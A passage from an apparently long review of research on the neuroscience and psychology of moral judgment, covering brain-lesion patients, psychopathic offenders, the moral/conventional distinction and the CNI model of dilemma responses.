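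The vmPFC patients gave normal ratings to harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts to harm but, as Moran and colleagues mentioned, were unusually lenient about failed attempts. All nine thought that trying and failing to poison a friend was more permissible than poisoning her by accident. The comparison groups tended to make the opposite judgment, but this difference was not reliable.

The patients rated Grace's failed attempt as worse than innocently putting sugar in the coffee. The friend drinks sugar and is fine in both cases, and only Grace's intention differs, so the patients must have noticed her intention and given it some weight. Like Moran and colleagues, Young and colleagues therefore attribute the leniency to a missing emotional reaction to her intention, rather than a failure to understand it. Without that reaction, they argue, the patients judge mostly by what happened.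 The researchers didn't measure emotion during the task, so this is an inference from the patients' known emotional problems.

### Why do the patients answer this way?

The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* concludes that vmPFC patients can't foresee the effects of their actions and respond to them emotionally, and can't take account of things outside their current experience, such as other people's intentions. This combines three explanations worth separating: the patients may have lost an emotion, be bad at imagining outcomes, or make poor use of intentions.

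Poor use of intentions would explain many of the patients' judgments. If you push the stranger, you use his body to stop the trolley, whereas if you flip the switch, the death on the side track is only a side effect. Someone who looked only at results would treat the two cases alike. They would also be lenient about failed murders, and they would still condemn abandoning a baby, because that turns out badly for the baby. But poor use of intentions doesn't easily explain judgments about harming relatives. When you divert a trolley towards your brother, his death is as much a side effect as a stranger's would be. If vmPFC patients are more willing than other people to do this, something other than intention must make other people less willing, and the obvious candidate is their feelings for their brother.

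A general reduction in emotion can't explain the vmPFC patients' moral judgments. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that these patients refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game more often than other people do. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Someone offered $2 out of $10 would gain $2 by accepting, but may refuse out of annoyance. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore rejects any simple explanation in terms of altered emotion, because the patients seem to react with too little emotion to sacrificial dilemmas but too much to unfair offers.

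Koenigs and colleagues think the two tasks involve different emotions. An insulting offer provokes frustration, which vmPFC patients control badly, while a dilemma calls for concern for others, which they lack. The results also fit Bechara and Damasio's distinction between anticipated and present events. The insulting offer is happening to Priya, while the stranger on the bridge exists only in a story. A reader also has to infer Grace's intention. If patients lose feeling only about imagined or inferred events, that could explain their responses to the dilemmas, the failed attempts and the Ultimatum Game.

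Another possibility is that the patients have the emotion but can't use it. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes a theory by Amitai Shenhav and Greene that the vmPFC integrates different considerations into a moral judgment. On this theory, a patient might be horrified by the thought of pushing the stranger and still fail to weigh that horror against the five lives. The missing skin responses count against this possibility, but not decisively, because someone can be upset without sweating.

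One recent trial in healthy people supports a role for emotion. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports that people who took oxytocin approved fewer personal harms than people who took a placebo, and attributes this to greater guilt and shame. The effect was moderate. However, the oxytocin group didn't differ reliably on this measure from the group that took vasopressin, another hormone, so the result needs repeating.

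### People who can't picture the scene

If weak imagination explained the vmPFC patients' answers, other people who imagine scenes poorly should also approve more sacrifices. Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory and makes it hard to picture scenes in detail. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave the Iowa scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men.

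The hippocampal patients approved 33.8% of the high-conflict acts, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. They answered the other scenarios normally and could follow the stories. Afterwards they said they had gone with their gut feeling against harming anyone, and most hadn't pictured the high-conflict scenes in much detail. The healthy men also described initial horror at killing, but they had pictured what would happen and thought about the lives they could save.

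McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients couldn't imagine the benefits vividly enough to outweigh their aversion. Weak imagination alone is therefore unlikely to explain the vmPFC patients' answers, because here it seems to have had the opposite effect. The vmPFC patients may also imagine scenes poorly, but they seem to lack the aversion, so nothing stops them from choosing the option that saves more lives.

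The hippocampal patients also had stronger skin responses than the healthy men in every kind of scenario, including one about which way to steer a turnip harvester. This fits the idea that emotion overwhelmed them, but they were more aroused in general, not just by the thought of killing.

Approval rates evidently vary a great deal between groups of healthy people. The healthy men in McCormick and colleagues' study approved 65.0%, almost as many as the 70.5% that was considered abnormal in the Iowa vmPFC patients. A patient's score therefore means little except in comparison with people of similar background who took the same test, and it is hard to call any particular rate a symptom. This weakens the comparison that McCormick and colleagues make between their hippocampal patients' 33.8% and the Iowa patients' 70.5%.

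Other studies of hippocampal damage have had different results. In a 2016 study, most patients answered normally, but a few approved far more sacrifices than usual. In a 2021 study, patients whose damage extended to the amygdala on one side approved fewer, but one patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides approved more.

### People for whom sacrifice "hurts too much"

The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that many people associate with fear. In Nautilus' *How your brain decides what matters*, the psychologist Elizabeth Phelps describes it more broadly as a network of specialised parts that help detect what we care about so that we can make decisions. If the simple view is right that damage to an emotional region makes people more utilitarian, people with amygdala damage should approve more sacrifices.

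van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found the reverse. They studied five people from Namaqualand, a poor rural region of South Africa, who have Urbach-Wiethe disease. In these five, the rare genetic disorder had damaged one part of the amygdala, the basolateral part, on both sides of the brain and spared the rest. The researchers translated the Iowa scenarios into Afrikaans and compared the five with 11 healthy people of similar age, intelligence, income and religion.

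All 11 healthy people said they would flip the switch to save five lives, but none of the patients said they would. Ten of the 11 healthy people, and again none of the patients, said yes to killing one person in a vaccine test to save millions. Across all the sacrificial dilemmas, the patients said yes about 61 percentage points less often, and every patient said yes to fewer dilemmas than any healthy person did. The two groups didn't differ reliably in moral scenarios where nobody had to die.

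The patients could accept some harm for a greater benefit. More than half of them would encourage people to take a vaccine that protects many but makes a small number ill, and the healthy group answered similarly. Perhaps this was easier because nobody in that scenario chooses who will be harmed.

When the researchers asked about the switch dilemma, the patients understood that five people would die if they refused. Four of the five patients said they couldn't do it because it was too upsetting or painful ("hurts too much"). The fifth could say only that refusing felt like the best thing to do. If anything, these patients seem to have felt more about the one person than healthy people do, so they aren't evidence that people with less emotion are less likely to sacrifice one person to save five. Their case also shows that you can't infer someone's emotions from damage to an "emotional" brain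 region.

van Honk and colleagues explain the results with two ways of valuing a choice. Suppose Lena always drives to work by the same road because it has always been quick. She values the road itself, from habit, and doesn't think about where each turn leads. This is model-free choice. If she hears that a bridge is closed and works out a new route from her knowledge of the town, she is making a model-based choice. In the same way, a person may treat killing as bad in itself because of years of learning, or may work out what this particular killing would lead to. Experiments on rodents suggest that choices based on outcomes need the basolateral amygdala. Without it, van Honk and colleagues argue, the patients know that five people will die but can't give that outcome its usual weight.

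Greene originally contrasted emotion with reasoning, but on this account both ways of choosing are emotional. Omar saves the five partly because their deaths matter to him. Someone who didn't mind any of the deaths wouldn't find five worse than one just by counting them. A person who felt nothing about anyone might flip the switch because of a rule about saving lives, or might do nothing. "Less emotion, more utilitarian" is therefore at best a claim about one emotion, the aversion to doing harm, in people who still want the five to live.

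This account needs testing on more people before researchers rely on it heavily. The finding is based on five patients with the same genetic disease from one region, and their explanations came from a short interview afterward. Every healthy participant flipped the switch, which is unusual and made the contrast larger than it might have been elsewhere.

People usually give up more money for a close friend than for a stranger, a pattern economists call social discounting. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that generosity drops more sharply with social distance in people with damage to the basolateral amygdala. For example, if most people would give a sister $50, a neighbour $30 and a stranger $15, someone with steeper discounting might give $50, $15 and nothing. The patients' empathy, personality and number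 of social contacts didn't explain the difference. The researchers had expected that people could be generous without this region, but would need it to adjust their generosity to how close they are to the other person.

The result fits badly with part of the 2022 account. In an earlier trust game, patients with this damage had invested twice as much in strangers as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return. Partly for that reason, van Honk and colleagues speculated that the patients don't routinely distinguish between themselves and others. Steeper discounting suggests that they distinguish quite sharply, at least when the other person is a stranger. Steeper discounting also doesn't explain why the patients refuse to sacrifice anyone. If strangers matter less to them, they have less reason to save the five people on the main track, but also less reason to spare the stranger on the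 side track.

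## Psychopathic offenders retested on moral and conventional wrongs, 2007 to 2014

Nichols and Prinz both relied on Blair's finding that psychopaths don't properly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But the men in Blair's first study failed by condemning everything. Blair asked about each act separately, so a man could condemn them all to look reformed, without revealing whether he saw a difference.

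### Sorting the acts into two kinds

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed this option. They gave 109 offenders 16 short scenarios and told them that half of the acts would be wrong even without a rule against them. The offenders had to say which ones.

Suppose Victor follows the instructions and puts eight acts in each group. If he puts a beating among the conventional wrongs, he must also put a conventional wrong, such as wearing pyjamas to work, among the moral ones. With no other mistakes, he would score 14 out of 16, while guessing would give him about eight. He gains nothing by being strict, because he can't call all 16 acts moral wrongs.

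The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts into moral and conventional wrongs. According to Levy, psychopaths also did as well as a healthy comparison group from outside prison. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. A weak relationship could still exist, since a study of 109 people has a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.27 or more.

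Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, which leaves less than half for anything else to explain. He also found that offenders with higher scores on the affective part of the PCL-R did worse. Blair's theory attributes the errors to a missing response to others' distress, so it predicts them in men who lack remorse and empathy, not in men who score highly because they are impulsive or have a long criminal record. The affective result therefore gives Blair some support, even though the total score did not predict performance. It needs to be replicated, though, because testing several parts of a checklist makes a chance finding more likely.

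The study weakens the best argument for Blair's reading of his own results, which was that the psychopaths condemned too much because they couldn't tell which rules a decent person would be relaxed about. Psychopathic offenders apparently can tell, at least when they are told how many such rules are on the list.

### Young offenders

Dolan and Fullam kept Blair's stories and his separate questions but tested 115 boys, mostly aged about 16, in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England. All of them had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour in young people. The researchers divided them into high (45 boys), medium (31) and low (39) groups by their scores on the youth version of the psychopathy checklist. The interviewer didn't know the boys' scores. Staff at the institutions had no access to the boys' answers, so the boys had less reason to try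 to impress them.

While the normal school rules applied, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional wrongs equally well. The high group was more permissive than the low group about both kinds of act, and thought breaches of convention less serious. Blair's adult psychopaths did the reverse, and boys trying to look reformed would be unlikely to answer this way.

When the boys had to imagine that the teacher allowed the acts, the high group distinguished moral from conventional wrongs less clearly than the medium group did. This resembles Blair's result with children. But if psychopathy weakens the distinction, the high group should have differed most from the low group, and the difference Dolan and Fullam report is between the high and medium groups. They describe their findings as only a partial replication.

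An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes another study in which juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits accurately distinguished moral from social violations but rated the moral ones as less serious. The researchers found a broader range of abnormalities than has been found in adults. They suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at giving socially desirable answers. The second explanation would make the adults' good performance less reliable as evidence of their moral judgment.

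### Knowing what other people condemn

Levy objects that the forced-choice test changed the question. Blair asked offenders whether an act was wrong regardless of the rules. In Levy's view, Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked whether normal people would think so. A psychopath could learn to sort hitting and talking without believing that either is wrong, much as a tourist at a temple could learn which acts offend the local people.

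Levy also thinks the researchers made the task easier by saying that half the acts belonged in each group. On his account, intelligent psychopaths can pick up the pattern in how other people use moral words. When that fails, they must rely on their own judgment, which would explain why the men with the greatest emotional deficits made more mistakes.

Correctly sorting moral from conventional wrongs doesn't show that an offender believes anything is wrong. But accepting this also narrows the claim, which philosophers had based on Blair's results, that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Someone who can pick out the acts that people would condemn even without a rule knows a good deal about the concept of a moral wrong. The remaining question is whether he shares other people's view of those acts.

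In a 2014 follow-up called *What's wrong?*, Aharoni and colleagues separated what offenders think from what they believe society thinks. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a similar online study of American workers, in which some participants said whether they personally found the act in a moral dilemma acceptable and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differ only in what they know about society's standards, psychopathy should be related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that knowledge and personal standards both play a part. However, the participants were ordinary people with varying levels of psychopathic traits, and few would be likely to reach the threshold used in prisons.

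Asking both questions may not be enough, because a man who wants to seem normal can give society's answer to both. An experimenter could get around this by asking about unfamiliar practices, such as a greeting ritual from an invented village. The ritual would hurt a child in some versions and be harmless in others. For each version, the experimenter would tell some participants that most people who hear about it approve, and tell others that most disapprove. A man who only repeats opinion should agree with the supposed majority. If he thinks that hurting a child is wrong in itself, he should condemn the painful version even when told that most people approve.

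Healthy people also defer to majorities to some extent, so the test would have to compare groups and keep the answers anonymous. Such a test could check Levy's prediction that psychopaths who have no reason to make a good impression will deny that some moral rules bind them at all.

A psychopath who passed would still not have shown that he felt anything. He might condemn the ritual because he had worked out that it hurts the child and that nothing justifies hurting her. But rationalists say that moral judgment can consist of exactly this kind of reasoning, so his passing would be much stronger evidence against sentimentalism than correctly sorting moral and conventional wrongs is.

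### Is the test any good?

All these studies assume that people treat harmful acts as wrong whatever an authority says. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that the evidence for this came almost entirely from playground offences. Researchers had chosen these because small children would understand them, but Blair also used them to test imprisoned killers.

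Kelly and colleagues wrote more adult scenarios and tested 1,635 people online. In one, elite American commandos used to train with mock interrogations in which instructors threatened and physically abused them. Nobody was permanently injured, but trainees often had bruises or injuries for a week or more. The Pentagon has now banned the abuse, but Sergeant Anderson continues it against his superiors' orders. Some participants judged whether this was OK, then whether it would be OK if the Pentagon had never banned the abuse and his superiors had told him it was acceptable. Others got the two versions in reverse order.

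| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission made a difference in every case. Many ordinary people would "fail" the authority question about Sergeant Anderson, and nobody would conclude that they lack empathy. The study shows that harm doesn't reliably produce the expected answer. But most people still condemned four of the six acts even when they were not prohibited, so it doesn't show that people generally treat harm like talking in class.

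Some of the shift may also have causes other than authority itself. When Anderson breaks the ban, he disobeys orders as well as hurting people, so the second column combines two offences. A participant who accepts the abuse when the army allows it may also think it isn't wrong because it prepares trainees for capture, just as a surgeon may cut people to treat them. Levy gives the example of boxers, who waive their right not to be punched, though in that case the victim gives permission rather than an authority.

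Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the argument in 2009, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. In 2015, Fessler and colleagues published a study of seven societies in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Piazza and Sousa answered that moral judgments don't vary like this when injustice is at stake. If they are right, the task needs stories about unjust harm, because a story that mentions only bruises leaves people to decide whether the harm is unjust.

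The philosopher Victor Kumar defends the distinction differently. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, like gold or water, whose members share a cluster of properties for some underlying reason. For moral judgment, these are the features the task tests for, such as independence from authority. But Kumar says a member can lack some of these properties. A tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, and someone who condemns Anderson's conduct may still be making a moral judgment even if he would accept the conduct with the Pentagon's approval.

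This is a reasonable defence of the distinction, but it doesn't make the task a valid test of individuals. If a sincere moral judgment can lack one of the usual properties, then a psychopath who gives the wrong answer about authority may still be making one. Kumar himself thinks philosophers have read too much into Blair's results. He says psychopaths have an incomplete grasp of moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments", which resemble moral judgments but lack some of their features.

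### Healthy people who answer like Blair's psychopaths

Many people without psychopathy also treat conventions as moral rules. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Mordecai Nisan on children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. These children gave most of the usual moral responses to every offence he asked about, including calling a teacher by his first name. Their upbringing explains this better than a missing response to distress does.

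Thinking style matters as well. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, gave American adults puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who did badly were more likely to say that a harmless breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work, would be wrong even in a society that had agreed to allow it. To answer the question about convention correctly, a person has to set aside the rule he knows and imagine life without it. Blair's psychopaths had normal intelligence, but an impulsive man might not bother to do this, and would then say, as they did, that talking in class would be wrong even if it were allowed, whatever he felt about victims.

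The task may not measure an emotional response in healthy people either. In 2009 Royzman and two colleagues repeated Nichols's experiment about the dinner guest who spits in his water, and asked whether the spitting had affected anyone negatively. They found that 71% of participants said it had, and these people were more likely to condemn the spitting even if the host allowed it. Sensitivity to disgust, which the researchers measured two weeks before the task, didn't predict whether people thought the spitting would be wrong without a rule against it, but judgments of harm did.

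Kelly and colleagues found another problem for Nichols's view that strong feelings set such rules apart from conventions. They asked internet users about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, a practice that presumably disgusts most of those surveyed. If disgust made the rule seem universal, participants should have judged the practice the same way everywhere. Instead, 74% accepted it in foreign cultures and 56% in Northern California.

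Passing the moral/conventional task shows that someone knows which acts people around him would condemn even if no rule forbade them. It doesn't show that he condemns those acts himself or feels anything about them. A failure is even harder to interpret, because it may come from a strict upbringing, careless thinking or a wish to impress the parole board. The task's best remaining evidence for Nichols's premise that psychopaths don't properly grasp that hurting people is wrong is that offenders with high affective scores sorted the acts less accurately. A good follow-up would compare these men with other offenders of the same intelligence, without telling either group how many of the acts were moral wrongs.

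## Psychopathy and utilitarian answers, 2009 to 2024

If vmPFC patients approve more sacrifices because they have lost the usual aversion to hurting people, then psychopaths, who supposedly lack the same aversion, should approve more of them too. Sacrificial dilemmas also make it harder for offenders to fake good answers. A prisoner who wants to look reformed knows that he should condemn hitting, but it is less obvious which answer to a trolley dilemma would make him look reformed.

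### Two studies of offenders

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, 2010) gave 21 dilemmas from the vmPFC research to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. They counted an offender as psychopathic if he scored at least 26 on the PCL-R. The men also took a standard stress test, which raised the stress hormone cortisol in both comparison groups but not reliably in the psychopaths.

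All three groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ reliably from the other two groups' on either kind of dilemma. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas without normal emotional processing, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

With so few psychopaths, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It had a good chance of detecting a difference between the two groups of offenders only if it was about one standard deviation or more, roughly the difference in height between an average man and one taller than five men in six. The psychopaths did approve more often than both comparison groups in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the sacrifice would help other people. In four of those, the difference was between 20 and 40 percentage points. The stress test also provides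 little evidence about the emotions that matter most here, because a man can stay calm under pressure and still feel pity or guilt.

The paper's title overstates its findings. The men answered the question "Would you do it?" about cases on which healthy people disagree, so answering like other people doesn't show that they know right from wrong. The researchers also didn't measure how much anyone cared. They inferred from the psychopaths' crimes that these men didn't care.

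In 2012, Michael Koenigs, who had led the 2007 study of vmPFC patients, and three colleagues got a different result with 48 prisoners. According to Marshall and colleagues, the psychopathic prisoners gave more utilitarian answers than the others to impersonal dilemmas specifically. On personal dilemmas, psychopaths with low anxiety gave more utilitarian answers than those with high anxiety.

The result for anxiety makes sense if negative emotion holds people back from the sacrifice. An anxious psychopath may still dread pushing a man off a bridge, even if he feels no pity for the man. The result for impersonal dilemmas is harder to explain, because Greene's theory predicts normal answers to them, like those vmPFC patients give. So even when psychopaths give more utilitarian answers, they don't seem to do it in the same way as vmPFC patients.

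Cima and colleagues also describe brain scans from 2009 of psychopaths who were not in prison. They answered the dilemmas normally, but had less activity than other people in the amygdala and more in a frontal region associated with deliberate reasoning. Perhaps they reasoned their way to answers that other people reach partly by feeling, though brain activity alone can't establish this.

### Saying that you would do it

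Researchers can recruit far more participants by measuring psychopathic traits with a questionnaire. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found a correlation of 0.38 between these traits and utilitarian answers in 208 American undergraduates. Few of these students would probably count as psychopaths in a prison study. But the finding challenged the view that utilitarian answers show a special concern for the greater good, because callous people seem unlikely to have more of that concern than others.

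*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, a 2015 paper by Guy Kahane and four colleagues, supports this doubt. People who found sacrificing someone in personal dilemmas less wrong were no more likely to hold utilitarian beliefs about real life (correlation −0.03). People who held such beliefs said they would give more of a hypothetical sum to charity. Someone who would push the stranger may therefore have no particular interest in helping strangers.

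One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that psychopathic traits affect what people say they would do, but not what they think is acceptable. For *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues gave 102 French students, 91 of them women, ten moral dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it.

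Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The effect came from the part of the questionnaire about callousness and manipulation. Students who scored ten points higher on that part had about 50% higher odds of saying "I would". This fits the idea that psychopaths judge normally and lack only the motivation to act accordingly. But the evidence is thin, because the result for the total score barely reached statistical significance, and a reliable effect on one question but not the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

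Tassy and colleagues suggested that Cima's team had found no difference because they asked what was moral, whereas Koenigs and Bartels had asked what people would do. But Cima's team report that they also asked "Would you?", so the wording of the question can't explain the difference in results.

Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, asked 60 male offenders in Germany what they found acceptable and what they would do. Half of the men scored at least 25 on the PCL-R. In the ordinary version of the task, the total PCL-R score predicted neither answer.

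Men with high scores on the affective part of the checklist gave fewer utilitarian answers to both questions once the researchers combined all versions of the task and took the rest of the checklist into account. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of feeling for the victim made people utilitarian. Men with high scores on the interpersonal part, which covers charm, lying and manipulation, were more willing to make the sacrifice.

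One reason not to rely on this result is that the two parts of the checklist overlap a lot. Callous men also tended to be manipulative (the correlation was 0.64). Isolating callousness in effect depends on men who are callous but not manipulative, and a sample of 60 contains few of them. Taken alone, the affective score correlated only weakly with the answers, between −0.13 and −0.28. But these correlations were also negative, so the study does not support the idea that the most callous offenders are the most utilitarian.

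### Accidents

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues used stories like the one about Grace and the white powder rather than sacrificial dilemmas, in which every act is deliberate. Their participants were inmates of a Wisconsin prison: 20 psychopaths, who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and 25 men who scored 20 or less. The men rated acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

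| Type of act | Psychopaths | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Failed attempt to harm | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Accidental harm | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Harmless act | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The groups differed only about accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently. Young and colleagues think that most people blame Grace a little for accidentally poisoning her friend because the death upsets them, even though they know she meant no harm. A psychopath who isn't upset would judge her only by her innocent intention. This would also explain why the psychopaths judged the other acts normally, because anyone who understands Grace's intention can condemn a deliberate poisoning or a failed attempt without feeling anything for the friend.

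However, the psychopaths may have focused on the intention in these stories and ignored the death. Other research suggests that once psychopaths focus on one thing, they pay little attention to information that conflicts with it. The researchers think both explanations could be partly right, and their experiment can't distinguish between them.

The psychopaths' judgment was also not clearly worse than the others'. In the version these prisoners read, the container of poison is labelled "sugar", so it is hard to see what Grace did wrong. If the other prisoners blamed her only because the death was upsetting, the psychopaths' verdict may be fairer. The difference would then show that emotion influences ordinary verdicts, but not that good verdicts need it.

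The difference was fairly consistent. Psychopaths were more lenient about 37 of the 48 accidents, and 15 of the 20 psychopaths were more lenient than the average non-psychopath. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and 19 prisoners with scores between 21 and 29 answered just like the low scorers. So the leniency may appear only in people with very high scores, or it may have been partly chance.

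### Causing fear

According to Blair's theory, psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress, but most tests of moral judgment are about physical harm, which anyone can learn to condemn. So Cardinale and Marsh (2015) tried to test reactions to fear separately in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. They quote a psychopathic sex offender who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

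In their first study, 40 people from a university and the surrounding community rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone. People with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of threats such as "You better watch your back". Psychopathic traits did not predict how much weight participants gave to physical harm on a separate questionnaire.

The next two studies, with 39 and 51 people, used stories that varied fear and harm independently. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him:

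- He sees it coming, flinches, and the rock knocks him out (fear and harm).
- He has already walked past, and the rock knocks him out before he notices anything (harm only).
- He sees it coming and flinches, but you deliberately miss and he runs away (fear only).
- He has already walked past, you deliberately miss, and he never notices (neither).

Everyone thought it was worse to injure the man than to miss him unnoticed. People with few psychopathic traits also thought it was worse to frighten him than to miss him unnoticed, but people with many such traits didn't reliably rate the two differently. Both groups rated his fear about equally high. Those with many psychopathic traits apparently knew he was frightened but didn't think it mattered much, as you would expect of people with cognitive empathy but little affective empathy.

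These results depend on how Cardinale and Marsh analysed them. To compare high and low scorers, they divided people at the middle score, which was 258 in the third study, so people with nearly identical scores of 257 and 259 fell into different groups. With the full range of scores, the overall pattern was still statistically significant, but psychopathic traits did not reliably predict judgments about causing fear alone. The researchers suggest that high scorers may judge in a different way, so that the effect isn't gradual. That is possible, but they would need many more people to show it, ideally including some who score as high as psychopathic offenders.

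### How strong is the relationship overall?

Marshall and colleagues pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people who had answered sacrificial dilemmas or taken Kohlberg-style tests. They counted utilitarian answers and less advanced reasoning as signs of abnormal moral judgment. The correlation between abnormal judgment and psychopathy was 0.14 overall and 0.16 for the dilemmas alone.

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. Suppose researchers divide 200 people into the 100 with the most psychopathic traits and the 100 with the fewest, and half of all 200 give the abnormal answer to some question. With a correlation of 0.14, 57 people in the first group and 43 in the second would give that answer. Guessing someone's group from their answer would then be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

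Even this estimate may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so published studies can exaggerate an effect. But participants in five of the seven unpublished samples took only Kohlberg-style tests, so the kind of test may explain part of the gap. Other checks for publication bias found no clear sign of it.

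Correlations also varied widely between individual samples, from −0.41 to 0.67. Marshall and colleagues estimate that about 85% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance, but they could not explain most of it. The average correlation for personal dilemmas was only 0.06, although a missing aversion to harm should matter most in those dilemmas.

Very little of this evidence comes from offenders. Marshall and colleagues class seven of the 27 samples as forensic, and these include 373 people, less than a tenth of the total. Only two studies, by Cima's team in the Netherlands and Koenigs's team in Wisconsin, gave offenders sacrificial dilemmas. Their average correlation is 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. The analysis found no sign that offenders differ from students, but with so few offenders it could easily have missed a difference. The analysis is good evidence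 that psychopathic traits in ordinary people are at most weakly related to their answers on these tests, but much weaker evidence about psychopaths.

### The CNI model

A small correlation between psychopathy and utilitarian answers could mean that psychopathy hardly affects how people judge dilemmas, or that it has several effects that a single yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish. Someone who would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer doing something to doing nothing.

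Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model to separate these possibilities. As *Beyond Trolleyology* explains, the model estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers estimate them using dilemmas that come in four versions.

In one set, you direct a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign volunteer has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug whose side effects would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you let her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

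In the model, each answer results from up to three steps. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better overall consequences. If consequences don't determine the answer, then with probability N the person follows the norm, which forbids killing the volunteer and requires saving her. If neither determines the answer, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

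Giving the drug to stop a deadly virus has the same structure as pushing the stranger: consequences favour it, the norm forbids it, and it requires action. The chance of a yes, which is the utilitarian answer, is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Suppose Hugo has C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5. Out of 100 such decisions, consequences determine 20, and he says yes to all of them. The norm determines 30% of the other 80, which is 24, and he says no to those. He says yes to half of the remaining 56, or 28, so he gives the utilitarian answer 48 times out of 100.

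Iris has C = 0.1, N = 0.1 and I = 0.4. Her chance of a utilitarian answer is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6), or about 59%. A standard dilemma would therefore make Iris look more utilitarian than Hugo, although she is only half as sensitive to consequences. The other three versions reveal the difference:

| Would you ... | Better consequences | Norm | Hugo says yes | Iris says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
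| give the drug (deadly virus)? | Yes | No | 48% | 59% |
| give the drug (cramps)? | No | No | 28% | 49% |
| let her leave (cramps)? | Yes | Yes | 72% | 68% |
| let her leave (deadly virus)? | No | Yes | 52% | 58% |

Iris would kill the volunteer to prevent stomach cramps almost half the time, which no utilitarian would recommend. When the virus changes from deadly to mild, Hugo's rate of giving the drug falls by 20 percentage points and Iris's by only 10. These drops equal their values of C.

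To find N, we can compare the first and third rows. Consequences favour action in both, but the norm forbids it in the first and requires it in the third. Hugo's rate rises by 24 points, which is 30% of the 80 decisions that consequences didn't settle, so his N is 0.3. Real answers don't fit this neatly, so researchers look for the three values that best fit all four rates.

The three numbers describe only patterns of answers, so researchers can't infer from a high C that a person calculated anything, or from a low N that the person felt nothing.

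### What the model finds

Gawronski and Nyx Ng pooled the studies for *Beyond Trolleyology* and found that psychopathic traits correlated at −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences and −0.16 with preference for inaction. People high in psychopathy thus tend to give utilitarian answers mainly because norms about harm influence them less, and there is no sign that they care more about the greater good.

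This may also help explain why the correlation in ordinary dilemmas is so small. Low sensitivity to norms and a weak preference for inaction both make a utilitarian answer more likely, but low sensitivity to consequences makes it less likely, so the effects partly cancel. The relationship with norms is about three times as strong as the 0.14 that Marshall and colleagues found.

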